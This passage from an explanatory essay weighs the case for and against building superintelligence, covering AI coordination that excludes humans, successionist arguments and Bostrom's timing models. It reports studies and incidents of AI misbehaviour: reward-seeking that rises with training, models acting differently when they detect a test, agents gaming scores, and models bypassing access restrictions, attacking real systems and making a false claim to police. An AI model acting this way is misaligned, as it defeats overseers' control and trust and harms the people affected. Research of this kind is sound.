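A merger would take account of people only if a party to it cared about them or needed their consent. Suppose A and B have even odds in a war that would destroy a fifth of the solar system, and people would get nothing from the war. If the AIs needed people's consent to make peace, Nash's rule would divide the fifth saved equally among the three parties. People would get nearly 7 percent of the solar system, far more than the Earth. But if A and B could reach a deal without people, they would have no reason to give them anything. European governments made a similar deal at the Berlin Conference of 1884 and 1885, where they agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa without giving any African state a seat.

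Hanson has suggested that people could live among much more capable robots as retirees do in a foreign country, protected by laws that the robots need to deal with each other. Dai replies in another essay, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, that AIs able to merge their goals would not need laws to keep peace among themselves. That argument is only as strong as the case that AIs would merge. If they kept trading as separate parties, they might still want property rights, though they could easily write them to exclude humans.

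People would do better in a negotiated merger than in a war if even one weak AI cared about them, because a war might eliminate that concern. Suppose the weak AI's goals have a weight of 1 percent in the merged AI, and the other AIs simply want matter. Sparing the Earth would mean giving up 0.2 percent of the planets' mass. The merged AI would spare it if the weak AI considered the Earth's survival worth more than about a fifth of everything it could hope to achieve.

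Rivalry might help people for a while, since each AI would have a reason to seek their support as long as people controlled power stations, chip factories and armies. But a war between the AIs could destroy the Earth without either side intending it, particularly if it began here. Even an arms race could do so, because an AI that would have left the Earth alone without rivals might be unable to if a competitor would take the planet's resources and use them against it. Bostrom made a similar point about competition to colonise space, which he feared would use up resources that a singleton could have saved.

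## What is the case for building it?

The best reason to build a superintelligence is that it could help people, which it can do only if they survive. Other arguments would justify building one even if it replaced us. These are weaker because each assumes that machines would be conscious, relies on a disputed way of adding up welfare, or treats what will happen as if it ought to happen.

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. It is close to Cosmism, but a Cosmist accepts extinction as a risk, whereas a successionist may welcome replacement as the goal. Some people whom journalists call successionists hold the milder view that AI should run the world while humans go on living in it. Most successionist arguments are more detailed versions of ones de Garis listed.

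### Would more minds make a better universe?

Dan Faggella, an American AI market researcher, organises meetings about what should come after humanity. At one in New York in September 2025, described in *The people who want AI to replace humanity* (Samuel, 2026), he suggested that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He compared it to a flame and humanity to a torch. If AI could carry the flame much farther and feel kinds of bliss we can't imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it?

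This argument is powerful because of the number of minds involved. A computer that used the Sun's whole output could have the capacity of about 10^31 brains. If each brain's worth of computing supported one happy mind, these minds would outnumber living people by a billion trillion to one. Even someone who gave the machines only a one-in-a-billion chance of being conscious would expect, on average, a trillion happy machines for every person alive. Beckstead (2013) defended the more general claim that the far future matters overwhelmingly because it could contain so much value, but that claim doesn't require replacing anyone.

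This reasoning compares the two futures by the total welfare of everyone who would exist. Other ways of comparing them give a different answer. Suppose 10^31 machine minds, each with a welfare of 0.01, replace 8 billion people, each with a welfare of 1.

| What matters | People | Machines | Better future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 8 × 10^9 | 10^29 | Machines |
| Average welfare | 1 | 0.01 | People |
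| Welfare of those already alive | 8 × 10^9 | 0 | People |

The philosopher Derek Parfit called a result like the first row "repugnant", because an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living would count as better than a smaller, happy one. The last row is close to a common intuition, described by Broome and Morton in *The Value of a Person*, that adding a person to the world has no value in itself, even if that person would have a good life. David Heyd went further and held that value depends on the needs and interests of actual human beings, so it makes no sense to speak of value "to the world".

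These alternatives also have problems. If only people who are already alive count, it is hard to explain why anyone should avoid creating a mind that would do nothing but suffer. If average happiness is what counts, adding a happy person to a slightly happier population makes things worse. Counting the total, as the Cosmist does, is therefore a respectable option, but it implies more than most Cosmists propose. The Earth's matter would add only about 0.06 percent to a large swarm's capacity, but that is still equivalent to 6 × 10^27 brains. Anyone who cares only about the total would have to dismantle an inhabited Earth to gain that capacity.

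The total value of the machines' lives could also be negative, because nobody knows what a machine's life would be like. If each life were slightly worse than no life at all, building 10^31 machines would be the worst thing anyone had ever done.

### Would anyone be there?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined a society with astonishing wealth and technology but nobody in it who could feel anything. He called it a Disneyland without children. Its machines might do science, trade with one another and discuss philosophy without experiencing any of it. By the successionist's own standard, such a civilisation would be a worthless successor to us.

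*Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* explains that nobody can yet say for certain whether AI could be conscious, because researchers don't agree on the minimum that consciousness requires. Computational functionalists think the right computations are enough, whatever material carries them out, while biological naturalists think consciousness depends on properties of living things. They disagree about whether a simulated mind is more like a simulated storm, which makes nobody wet, or a simulated calculator, which can still add.

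A good thought experiment supports functionalism. Suppose surgeons replaced your neurons one at a time with chips that did exactly the same job. You would go on behaving as you do now, and it would be strange if your experience faded while you kept insisting it hadn't. But this supports attributing consciousness only to a machine that works much like a brain. An artilect designed to prove theorems or run mines might have nothing like the parts of a brain that make us conscious, however intelligent it was.

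A successionist could reply that even a small chance of 10^31 happy minds is worth a great deal. That possibility is a reason to find out whether machines can be conscious before letting them replace anyone, since those minds could still be created later.

The British cosmologist Martin Rees's view depends on whether the machines are conscious. Faggella summed it up in the title of his podcast interview, *Martin Rees*: if the machines are conscious, we should step aside. That conclusion needs another premise. Your neighbour's consciousness gives you good reason not to hurt her, but it doesn't oblige you to give her your house.

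### Are AIs our children?

Richard Sutton now defends Moravec's comparison between machines and children. Sutton is a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for his work on reinforcement learning. Landymore reported in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* that Sutton asked whether parents would want a button that could turn off a child who did the wrong thing.

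Most parents would be horrified, but they don't need a button, because a child takes nearly twenty years to grow up and then lives among billions of people of about the same strength, who can usually stop him if he turns out badly. A superintelligence might develop in months and have no equals. The company that builds it would also be putting everyone's family at risk, while parents mainly risk their own.

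For the comparison to hold, something that people care about must also pass from one generation to the next. Parents pass on genes, but also a language, habits, stories and some idea of how to treat others. Today's language models inherit some of this culture from human writing. But in the abstract of a lecture, *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) predicted that future AI will learn from its own experience instead of human data, which he thinks will make it much more powerful. Such an AI would inherit less of our culture, so it would be less like our child.

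In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said it was "our choice" whether to regard AIs as offspring and be proud of them or as strangers and be horrified. People can choose how to feel about AIs, but that choice won't affect what the AIs do. Patel pointed out that Nazis were human, and that we would still worry about handing power to a generation of them. He thought people should teach AI to be honest and to refuse to take part in harm, as good parents teach their children. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. There may not be, but parents teach children not to lie without settling that question first.

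Sutton also told Patel that AI begins an age of design. People can have children without understanding how intelligence works, he said, but they will understand the minds they design and be able to change them. That would be an advantage over parenthood, but current AI doesn't offer it, because developers train networks without fully understanding how they work.

The hardest question for Sutton is whether he would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe us out. According to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he answered that there is nothing "sacred about human DNA". That is true, but few people object to being killed because they think their DNA is sacred. He gave Patel a better answer when he said that change should be voluntary. Extermination would fail that test, so if Sutton means it, he is far from accepting human extinction by AI.

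Google co-founder Larry Page is often named alongside Sutton, but accounts of his view come from other people's memories of a party. The physicist Max Tegmark recalled him arguing with Elon Musk in 2015 that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, and Samuel writes that Page accused Musk of "speciesism". The accusation has some force, because a conscious machine's suffering would matter even though it isn't human. But if humans and machines count equally, sacrificing humans for machines is no more justified than the reverse.

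Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* (2025) describes our successors as grandchildren who will do wonderful things among the stars. It also says that the sudden extinction of people now alive shouldn't happen. That condition makes the comparison much more attractive, because grandchildren normally inherit after their grandparents have lived their lives. If people freely chose over many generations to have fewer children and more machine descendants, few would call it a massacre, and it would be quite different from what de Garis feared.

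### What would make a successor worthy?

Faggella wants the future to pass to a "worthy successor", an intelligence so powerful and wise that you would "gladly prefer" that it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. He gave the same name to a June 2025 symposium in San Francisco, which drew about 100 researchers, philosophers and technologists, according to a Wired report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. There he asked for two traits in particular, consciousness and "autopoiesis", by which he meant the ability to keep developing and to produce new kinds of experience.

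These conditions make his position much more careful than simple Cosmism. They also raise the question of who could check them.

| Condition | Possible evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| It is powerful | It solves problems that people can't | Power is the easiest condition to meet and the most dangerous to meet alone |
| It is wise | It makes good decisions over many years | The judges would be less wise than the candidate |
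| It is conscious | Its structure, behaviour and reports | Researchers have no agreed test |
| It keeps creating new value | What it does once it is in charge | By then nobody could replace it |
| You would gladly prefer it | An informed and free choice | It might be very good at persuading you, and others might refuse |

Asking the machine whether it is conscious would not help much. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whom Faggella interviewed in *Susan Schneider*, has argued that a fluent chatbot can seem convincingly conscious without being conscious. A system trained on human writing has been trained on many descriptions of pain and joy, so it could describe feeling them whether or not it did.

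If worthy minds were rare, even a good test could pass more unworthy machines than worthy ones. Suppose one candidate in 100 is worthy, and a test passes 95 percent of worthy candidates but only 5 percent of the others. Out of 10,000 candidates, 95 worthy ones and 495 unworthy ones would pass, so a machine that passed would have only a 16 percent chance of being worthy. Passing a second, equally accurate and independent test would raise that to 78 percent. But the tests would not be independent if a machine was trying to fool both.

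Faggella also thinks a worthy successor should have far more "potentia" than we do. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) writes that, as far as he can tell, potentia means "the spark of life". He is a former believer who calls the successionists' arguments compelling, though he now rejects them. If a sympathetic reader can't define the term more exactly, an inspector would have nothing to measure.

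The flame metaphor also supports more caution than Faggella draws from it. If consciousness is the rarest thing in the universe, then the only carrier known to work is extremely valuable, and nobody should destroy it before checking that its replacement is conscious.

Forethought's newsletter published a related proposal in 2026 to hand decisions to "philosophically reflective" AIs. The essay argues that AIs will probably be more virtuous than people and much better at making decisions, that they could keep up with an intelligence explosion, and that reflective ones would be less likely to make a terrible moral mistake. This is a case for letting AI govern, which need not involve anyone's death. Some of it is plausible, since a company can train an AI to be honest more thoroughly than a country can train its politicians. But the company can also train the AI to serve the company's interests.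 And if the AI concluded on reflection that people should no longer exist, we would have given up our grounds for objecting, because we put it in charge on the assumption that it knew better.

Faggella's conditions, if taken seriously, would rule out building a superintelligence until there was a way to check whether they were met. He might still call that a Cosmist position, but for now it would require laboratories to hold off building one, much as the Terrans want.

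### Does it matter that someone will build it anyway?

Sutton gave Patel four reasons to think that succession is inevitable:

1. Humanity has no single government or shared view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

He concluded that the future belongs to AI or to people whom AI has augmented. Patel accepted all four steps, and each is reasonable, but "inevitable" is too strong. If each step had a 90 percent chance of being right, given the ones before it, the chance that all four were right would be only 66 percent. The first step also doesn't rule out a ban, because countries can forbid something without a world government. In 1987 they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The fourth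 step is doubtful among humans, because the most intelligent people are rarely in charge, though a superintelligence's advantage would be far greater than theirs.

Even if the prediction is right, it doesn't establish whether the outcome will be good or when it will come. A mind that arrives in 500 years would fit Sutton's four steps as well as one that arrives in 2028. Sutton told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly, which leaves people a great deal to decide. Elsewhere he called AI the "inevitable next big step" in the universe's development and argued that people should therefore welcome it. In a 2025 speech, which BetaKit covered in *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*, he urged people to meet it with courage and pride. But people can have good reason to resist something inevitable, as they do when they go to the doctor to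 delay death.

Sutton also said that certain people and organisations stoke fear of AI and benefit from it, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). Some of them may, but companies that build AI benefit when people don't fear it, so neither side's motives show how dangerous AI is.

The competitive version of the argument is that someone will build a superintelligence, so it should be us. This could be a real justification, but only under certain conditions. Suppose a company cares only about avoiding disaster, and that building first would stop its rival from building at all. It should then go ahead only if

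risk from its own machine < chance that the rival would build one × risk from the rival's machine.

If a company's machine had a 30 percent chance of ending in disaster and its rival's had a 50 percent chance, the company should build only if the rival was more than 60 percent likely to go ahead. The company also has to be right that its machine is safer, which every competitor tends to believe about its own. Even two companies that would each stop if the other did may both build because each expects the other to, making their predictions self-fulfilling.

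In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes someone at a big AI laboratory who was helping to build a superintelligence and expected it to rule people permanently. He said this was not his preferred outcome, but "we cannot stop at this point". One employee's resignation might change very little, but the laboratories' staff could together change a great deal, so they are poorly placed to call the result inevitable.

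Musk's posts show how easily a forecast can become an aim. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and stops once the main software is running. In 2014, as Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* recounts, Musk hoped that humanity was not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. In April 2025 he wrote that it increasingly appeared to be one. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that in October 2026 he called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition" for a bootloader. He may only have been making the best of what he expected, but evidence that an outcome is more likely is not by itself a reason to stop fearing it and call it a success.

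### Can physics tell us what is good?

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement to develop advanced AI as fast as possible. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posts as Based Beff Jezos, founded it in 2022. Samuel reports that Verdon calls it a "meta-religion" of faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems, and has written that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Verdon thinks life and civilisation spread because they are good at capturing energy and using it up. In his view, more intelligent civilisations do this better, so physics favours them and people should help.

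Part of this is sound, because releasing heat makes a process hard to undo. At the microscopic level, a step that releases heat Q into surroundings at temperature T is e^(Q/kT) times as likely to run forwards as backwards. If it releases kT ln 2, the Landauer limit for erasing one bit, it is twice as likely to run forwards as backwards. Some physicists think this helps explain how matter with a steady supply of energy can organise itself into something like life.

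But the second law of thermodynamics requires only that total entropy doesn't fall. Entropy doesn't have to rise as fast as possible. For example, a tank of petrol can sit in a garage for years. Entropy also doesn't measure intelligence. When a shell at the Earth's distance from the Sun absorbs sunlight and re-emits the energy at 394 K, the outgoing radiation carries about 15 times as much entropy as the sunlight did. A shell of black dust at the same temperature would produce as much entropy as a Matrioshka brain, so it would serve equally well if the purpose of the universe were to use up energy.

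Even if physics did favour superintelligence, that would not make superintelligence good. Natural selection favoured the smallpox virus for centuries, and people were right to wipe it out. Verdon needs a further premise about what is worth having to get from "the universe tends towards this" to "we should help". If he supplies one, such as the value of conscious minds, his case rests entirely on that premise, and the thermodynamics gives no additional reason to build superintelligence.

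Sutton tells a similar story without the thermodynamics. He told Patel that the universe has four stages, running from dust and stars through planets and life to designed minds, and that we should be proud to bring about the last. But a later stage isn't necessarily better. Landymore noticed another tension in such accounts, which treat humans as expendable but give them a special role in the cosmos.

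Some wealthy supporters probably like e/acc for more ordinary reasons. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen listed its thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, put the label in his social media profile. This doesn't mean that either man would accept human extinction. A person can favour fast technical progress because it has made people healthier and richer, which is a much better argument.

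### What could it do for people?

Brad Carson, a former member of the US Congress, told Faggella's New York symposium that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella called him brave for saying so there, but outside the symposium this is the usual reason for building powerful AI. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025) recalls that even Yudkowsky, who wants to stop its development, has looked forward to perfect health and immortality if it goes well.

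About 60 million people die every year. A machine that found ways to prevent half of those deaths would save some 300 million people in ten years. That is a reason to build it whatever one believes about the value of artificial minds. The machine could also make food, energy and housing very cheap if robots did the work.

A superintelligence might also protect people from other dangers. The Mindplex essay argues that one moderately intelligent person with enough money and technology could create a plague that killed everyone, and that a superintelligence might catch that person in time. This point is serious because refusing to build the machine would not make the world safe. But the protector would need great power over everyone, and the essay also says that nobody can impose human values on a much smarter mind. It relies instead on the machine's own compassion. Less capable systems could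 watch for new diseases and find many cures, which would provide some of the same protection without that risk.

People must be alive to enjoy any of these benefits. A Cosmist in de Garis's sense can be identified by how they would judge a future in which humanity had died out and brilliant, happy machines had replaced it. De Garis would regret the deaths but still consider the artilects an achievement great enough to justify the risk. Someone who wanted superintelligence in order to cure cancer would consider that future a total failure. They might still accept some risk in return for the benefits, but they would judge that risk by what it meant for human lives, not by the value of a successor.

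People can also disagree about what it means for humanity to survive. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) distinguished people who want AI heirs from those who want to become posthuman themselves, by merging with machines or copying their minds into computers. De Garis calls the second group Cyborgs. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) described how the investor Peter Thiel hesitated before agreeing that the human race should survive, then said he wanted technology to transform people completely. Torres thinks both groups would end our species. That is fair if everyone else has to follow, but a person who chose to change and left others free not to would not be replacing them.

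Anyone who makes the human case also needs a way to keep humans in charge, or a good reason to trust the machine without one. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has denied that he wants to hand control to AI, but Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks his earlier writing and his colleagues' statements suggest otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, believes most AI companies know a handover is a bad solution but have no better one. If he is right, these companies are offering people the benefits of a superintelligence without knowing how people would keep those benefits.

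## What is the case against building it?

The main case against building a superintelligence is that nobody yet knows how to choose its goals, and people might not survive to correct a mistake. Other arguments appeal to consent, loyalty to humanity and keeping the choice open. These arguments are good reasons to wait but weaker reasons never to build it. How long to wait depends on whose lives count and how quickly safety research reduces the danger.

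### Why one mistake might be the last

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

Kraus (2025) fairly summarises their reasoning in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Developers train an AI rather than design its mind, so nobody can simply read its goals. Training a system to succeed also trains it to pursue goals, in the sense that a chess program pursues a win, but these may not be the goals its makers intended. Evolution favoured people who survived and had children, yet those people went on to invent ice cream and Doritos. Similarly, a system that behaved well in training might pursue something strange once it had new options, and have little reason to keep people around.

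Engineers usually learn from their failures, but Yudkowsky and Soares think this would be unusually hard with a superintelligence. They compare the problem to three others. Faults in a space probe often appear only after launch. A nuclear reaction can run away faster than its operators can respond. A computer's defences must hold against attackers looking for gaps, and a superintelligence could itself be the attacker. Developers can safely test weaker systems, but only because those systems couldn't kill everyone if they tried.

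Kraus replies that the argument leaves three questions open. The first is how hard alignment is, meaning giving an AI the goals its makers intend. Evolution, unlike AI training, had no engineers who could stop it, check the results and change the tests. The second is whether a misaligned machine would win, since it might face billions of other capable AIs and cheap programs that read everything it writes. The third is what the world would do beforehand. In the book's story, the makers of a superhuman AI called Sable do no real safety testing, and the world has no meaningful AI laws. Kraus finds this unrealistic, and he has a point, since at least one leading developer, Anthropic, now publishes regular reports on its models' misbehaviour.

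Collier complains in *More Was Possible* that the book doesn't fully explain its premises. Kraus identifies what may be the most important omission, an explanation of why there should be a clean break between AIs weak enough to study and the first one that could kill everyone. If abilities grow gradually, alignment methods will probably fail in small ways first, and each generation of AI can help align the next. If a system goes from harmless to unstoppable in a few weeks, nobody gets that practice. The argument from survival therefore depends partly on r, the number that determines whether AI progress would keep accelerating, and nobody has a good estimate of it.

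Extinction can be uncertain and still too likely to ignore. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that alignment fails, the same chance that a misaligned machine could then defeat us, and the same chance that nobody would stop it in time. The risk of extinction would be 12.5 percent, or about a billion expected deaths. These odds are only an illustration, but a critic of the book needs a much lower risk to conclude that building is safe.

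### What can present models show?

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) objects that nothing could prove the book wrong before the disaster happened. That is largely true of the claim that the first failure would be final. But researchers can test, and some have tested, whether training produces goals that nobody intended.

In reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores a model's answers. A model whose goal is to score highly behaves the same as one whose goal is to do what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards the right thing. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing tasks while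 OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and a second copy on documents in which the two were reversed. They then gave both copies a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version matched the grader's supposed preferences far more closely. This is good evidence for one step of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because more training made the model pursue the score more strongly. But these versions had no safety training, unlike the released o3. A model that seeks its grader's approval is also very different from one that plots against humanity. The worry is what it would do when nobody was grading it, or when it could take control of the grading.

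Developers have also caught finished models misbehaving. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that its Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), one model wrote to a local police department about a homicide and claimed to have seen someone matching the description. Anthropic judged the cases to have had minimal impact.

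It considered an earlier set of incidents much more serious. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that models including Mythos 5 had broken into real systems during security tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. When Anthropic later edited a transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, Mythos 5 still attacked. But Anthropic noted in its assessment that the models never strayed from the exercises they had been given, never hid the evidence, and sometimes tried to stop. This was bad behavior, but the models showed no sign of a long-term plan of their own.

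The most encouraging evidence comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents try to fix ten known faults in small models, including deception, flattery and power seeking. For each fault, five agents proposed training methods, tested them, read one another's results and tried again for up to 48 hours. On all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved the model's performance on a test the agents had not seen. The agents beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers, but the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

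In one of their smaller experiments, which matters more for superintelligence, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 percent on an alignment test, compared with 72 percent for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. Reaching a superintelligence safely would take many such steps, each with a weaker AI aligning a stronger one.

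This approach works only on faults that someone already knows how to measure. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment research has no clear score, so people and AIs could miss the same errors and become confident in an unsafe system, even if nobody sabotaged the research.

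Models can also recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 that the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. If models behave better when they think someone is watching, tests will make them look safer than they are. Tests can also make models look less safe. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its results a great deal.

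Experiments on present models can reveal faults that training produces and show whether developers can repair them, but even perfect scores wouldn't establish what a much stronger system would do the first time it could take over the world. If a model passed 10,000 independent tests, a statistician could be 95 percent confident that it would fail fewer than 3 in 10,000 tests of the same kind. But no test can give a model a real chance to take over the world, so that confidence doesn't extend to such a case.

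### Who agreed to the risk?

A company that launched a superintelligence with a 1 percent risk of causing human extinction would impose that risk on all 8.3 billion people, which amounts to 83 million expected deaths. Each person's risk of death from the launch would be 100 times the 1 in 10,000 that Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats as the most an industrial site may impose on a member of the public in a year.

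The one close precedent is the first atomic test, in 1945. Beforehand, physicists considered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped if the chance had been more than about three in a million. The physicists could calculate that the atmosphere wouldn't catch fire, but nobody can do the same calculation for the risk from a superintelligence.

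People accept some risks that others impose on them. Drivers endanger pedestrians, but the danger is small, the law limits it, pedestrians also benefit from roads, and those who are injured can sue. If a superintelligence caused human extinction, nobody would be left to sue or be compensated. The people deciding whether to build it may also be unusually willing to gamble. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

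The best reply is that people will also die if we wait. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that 170,000 people die every day and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. The people who would die during a delay haven't consented to it either.

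This reply defeats any demand for unanimous consent, because neither building nor waiting could get it. But a heart patient who chooses surgery risks only her own life, while a company that launched a superintelligence would risk everyone's, including those of healthy children. If people will die whichever choice is made, that is a reason to give the decision to an authority that answers to the public. The argument from consent therefore rules out a private decision to build, but not a public one.

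### Is it a prejudice to favour humans?

One argument for siding with humans applies even if the machines would be happier and wiser than we are. The British philosopher Bernard Williams made it in his essay *The Human Prejudice*, published posthumously in 2006. He thought the universe has no point of view from which anything could be important, so he didn't claim that humans are the most important things in it. In his view, things matter to someone, and we are the ones deciding. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who fairly conclude that the world would be better without us, and he thought anyone tempted to help them should face the question "Which side are you on?"

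The usual objection is that favoring humans is speciesism, an unjustified preference for one's own species. The philosopher Peter Singer, who popularized the term, argues that equal suffering deserves equal concern whoever feels it. A racist could also ask which side you are on, but Williams answered that racists usually feel the need to support their preference with false claims about other races, whereas "she's a human being" is a reason that needs no such support. That answer is a better defense of favoring humans over animals, which can't take part in the argument, than over an artilect that could ask why its own kind should count for less.

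Partiality is easier to defend if it is limited. A mother may save her own child before a stranger's, but she may not kill the stranger's child to get an organ for hers. By the same standard, people may refuse to be replaced, but they may not torture conscious machines. Refusing to create a machine wrongs no one, because a machine that doesn't exist yet isn't a stranger in need of rescue.

The argument from loyalty works only if loyalty limits what others can ask of us, however many of them there are. Counting machines for less than people would not be enough. If a star-powered computer could hold 10^31 minds and each counted for only a trillionth of a person, they would still outweigh everyone alive by more than a billion to one.

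In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Robin Hanson also objects that human values keep changing, and that our distant descendants might be almost as alien to us as an AI. He asks why we should accept them but not the machine. One answer is that cultural change normally leaves people alive to argue about it, and each generation can keep what it likes. Yudkowsky and Soares would add that an AI might not value anything we could recognise as good. They think a machine could feel joy, but only if people carefully built it to, so careless builders could destroy humanity without creating a worthy successor.

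### Would waiting keep the choice open?

If waiting turns out to have been too cautious, people can still build the machine later, but they can't reverse the decision to build it if it kills them. This argument is attractive because it doesn't require knowing how large the risk is.

Waiting is useful only if people learn from it, and they learn little from weak tests. In one of Bostrom's models, a system with a 20 percent chance of causing catastrophe fails each safety test 20 percent of the time. It would pass five tests 33 percent of the time, while a system with a 5 percent risk would do so 77 percent of the time. Five passes would therefore be weak evidence that a system was the safer of the two.

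Bostrom also thinks a delay could become permanent. He compares it to a swimmer who means to go in but keeps putting it off because the water is too cold. If healthy people who prefer to wait are always in charge, each new group of leaders could find a reason to postpone the launch. A ban might also push the work into military or secret programmes, or last long enough for chips to improve so much that progress would be explosive once it resumed.

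Delay has real dangers, but a permanent ban is easier to undo than extinction because it leaves people who can repeal it. Suppose a ten-year delay would raise humanity's chance of surviving the launch from 80 to 93 percent. Even someone who thought that never building a superintelligence was as bad as extinction should accept the delay, unless it had more than a 14 percent chance of becoming permanent or allowing another disaster to wipe us out.

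### How long is it worth waiting?

The case for hurrying can look overwhelming if future people count as much as present ones. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost while the energy of stars goes unused. He took a figure of 10^42 operations a second for each star from Bradbury's work on Matrioshka brains, and assumed that a human mind needs 10^17. Each star could then support 10^25 minds, and the 10^13 stars in our supercluster of galaxies could support 10^38. If each mind lived for a century, every second of delay would mean about 10^29 fewer lives.

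Bostrom nevertheless concluded that people who care about total welfare should put safety first. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay uses up a tiny fraction of the available time, whereas extinction loses all of it. If the future would last a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of about 10 million years, or 1 percent of that time.

Someone who cares only about people now alive can't wait that long, because those people will die in the meantime. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom took this view and assumed that a successful superintelligence would extend the average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400. Launching at once would then be better than never launching if the risk of extinction was below 97 percent, since a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years is worth slightly more than 40 years. If the machine added only 20 years to the average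 life, the limit would be 33 percent.

But the choice is rarely between now and never. Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. Bostrom's equations imply that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

(d − m) ÷ (d + s),

where d is the yearly death rate before the launch, m is the rate after a successful one, and s is the rate at which research reduces the risk. He used 1/40 for d and 1/1,400 for m, and a fall of a tenth a year makes s about 0.105. The answer is 18.6 percent, which takes only eight months to reach.

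His value for d greatly overstates how many people would die during a delay. A death rate of 1 in 40 matches an average remaining life of 40 years, but it implies that more than 200 million people will die in the next year. By his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day, the true number is about 62 million, or 0.75 percent of the population. In the first year of waiting, research would lower the risk by two percentage points, which would save 166 million lives on average, more than twice as many as would be lost to the delay. With the real death rate, the best wait is about 11 years, or nearer ten if we account for the ageing of people now alive.

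The same method works for someone who counts all future lives equally, except that the risk of waiting is that some other disaster ends humanity first.

| Whose lives count | Launch when the risk falls to | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive, at Bostrom's death rate | 18.6% | 8 months | 9 years |
| People now alive, at the real death rate | 6% | 11 years | 20 years |
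| Everyone for a billion years, with a 0.1% yearly risk of another disaster | 0.9% | 29 years | 38 years |
| Everyone for a billion years, with no other danger | 1 in 100 million | 160 years | 169 years |

Other assumptions shorten the wait. If life after the launch would be twice as good, and people discount future years at 3 percent, then under Bostrom's model they should launch immediately at a 20 percent risk. With the real death rate, they should wait about two and a half years. Age makes a bigger difference. An 80-year-old with a 5 percent chance of dying each year should accept a risk of about 32 percent, while a healthy 20-year-old loses almost nothing by waiting. If research made no progress, then under the model that counts only people now alive, they should launch at once even at a 95 percent risk, because the delay would achieve nothing. Bostrom said he wouldn't argue that counting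 only existing people is correct, and it is hard to see why anyone who cares about children not yet born would adopt that view.

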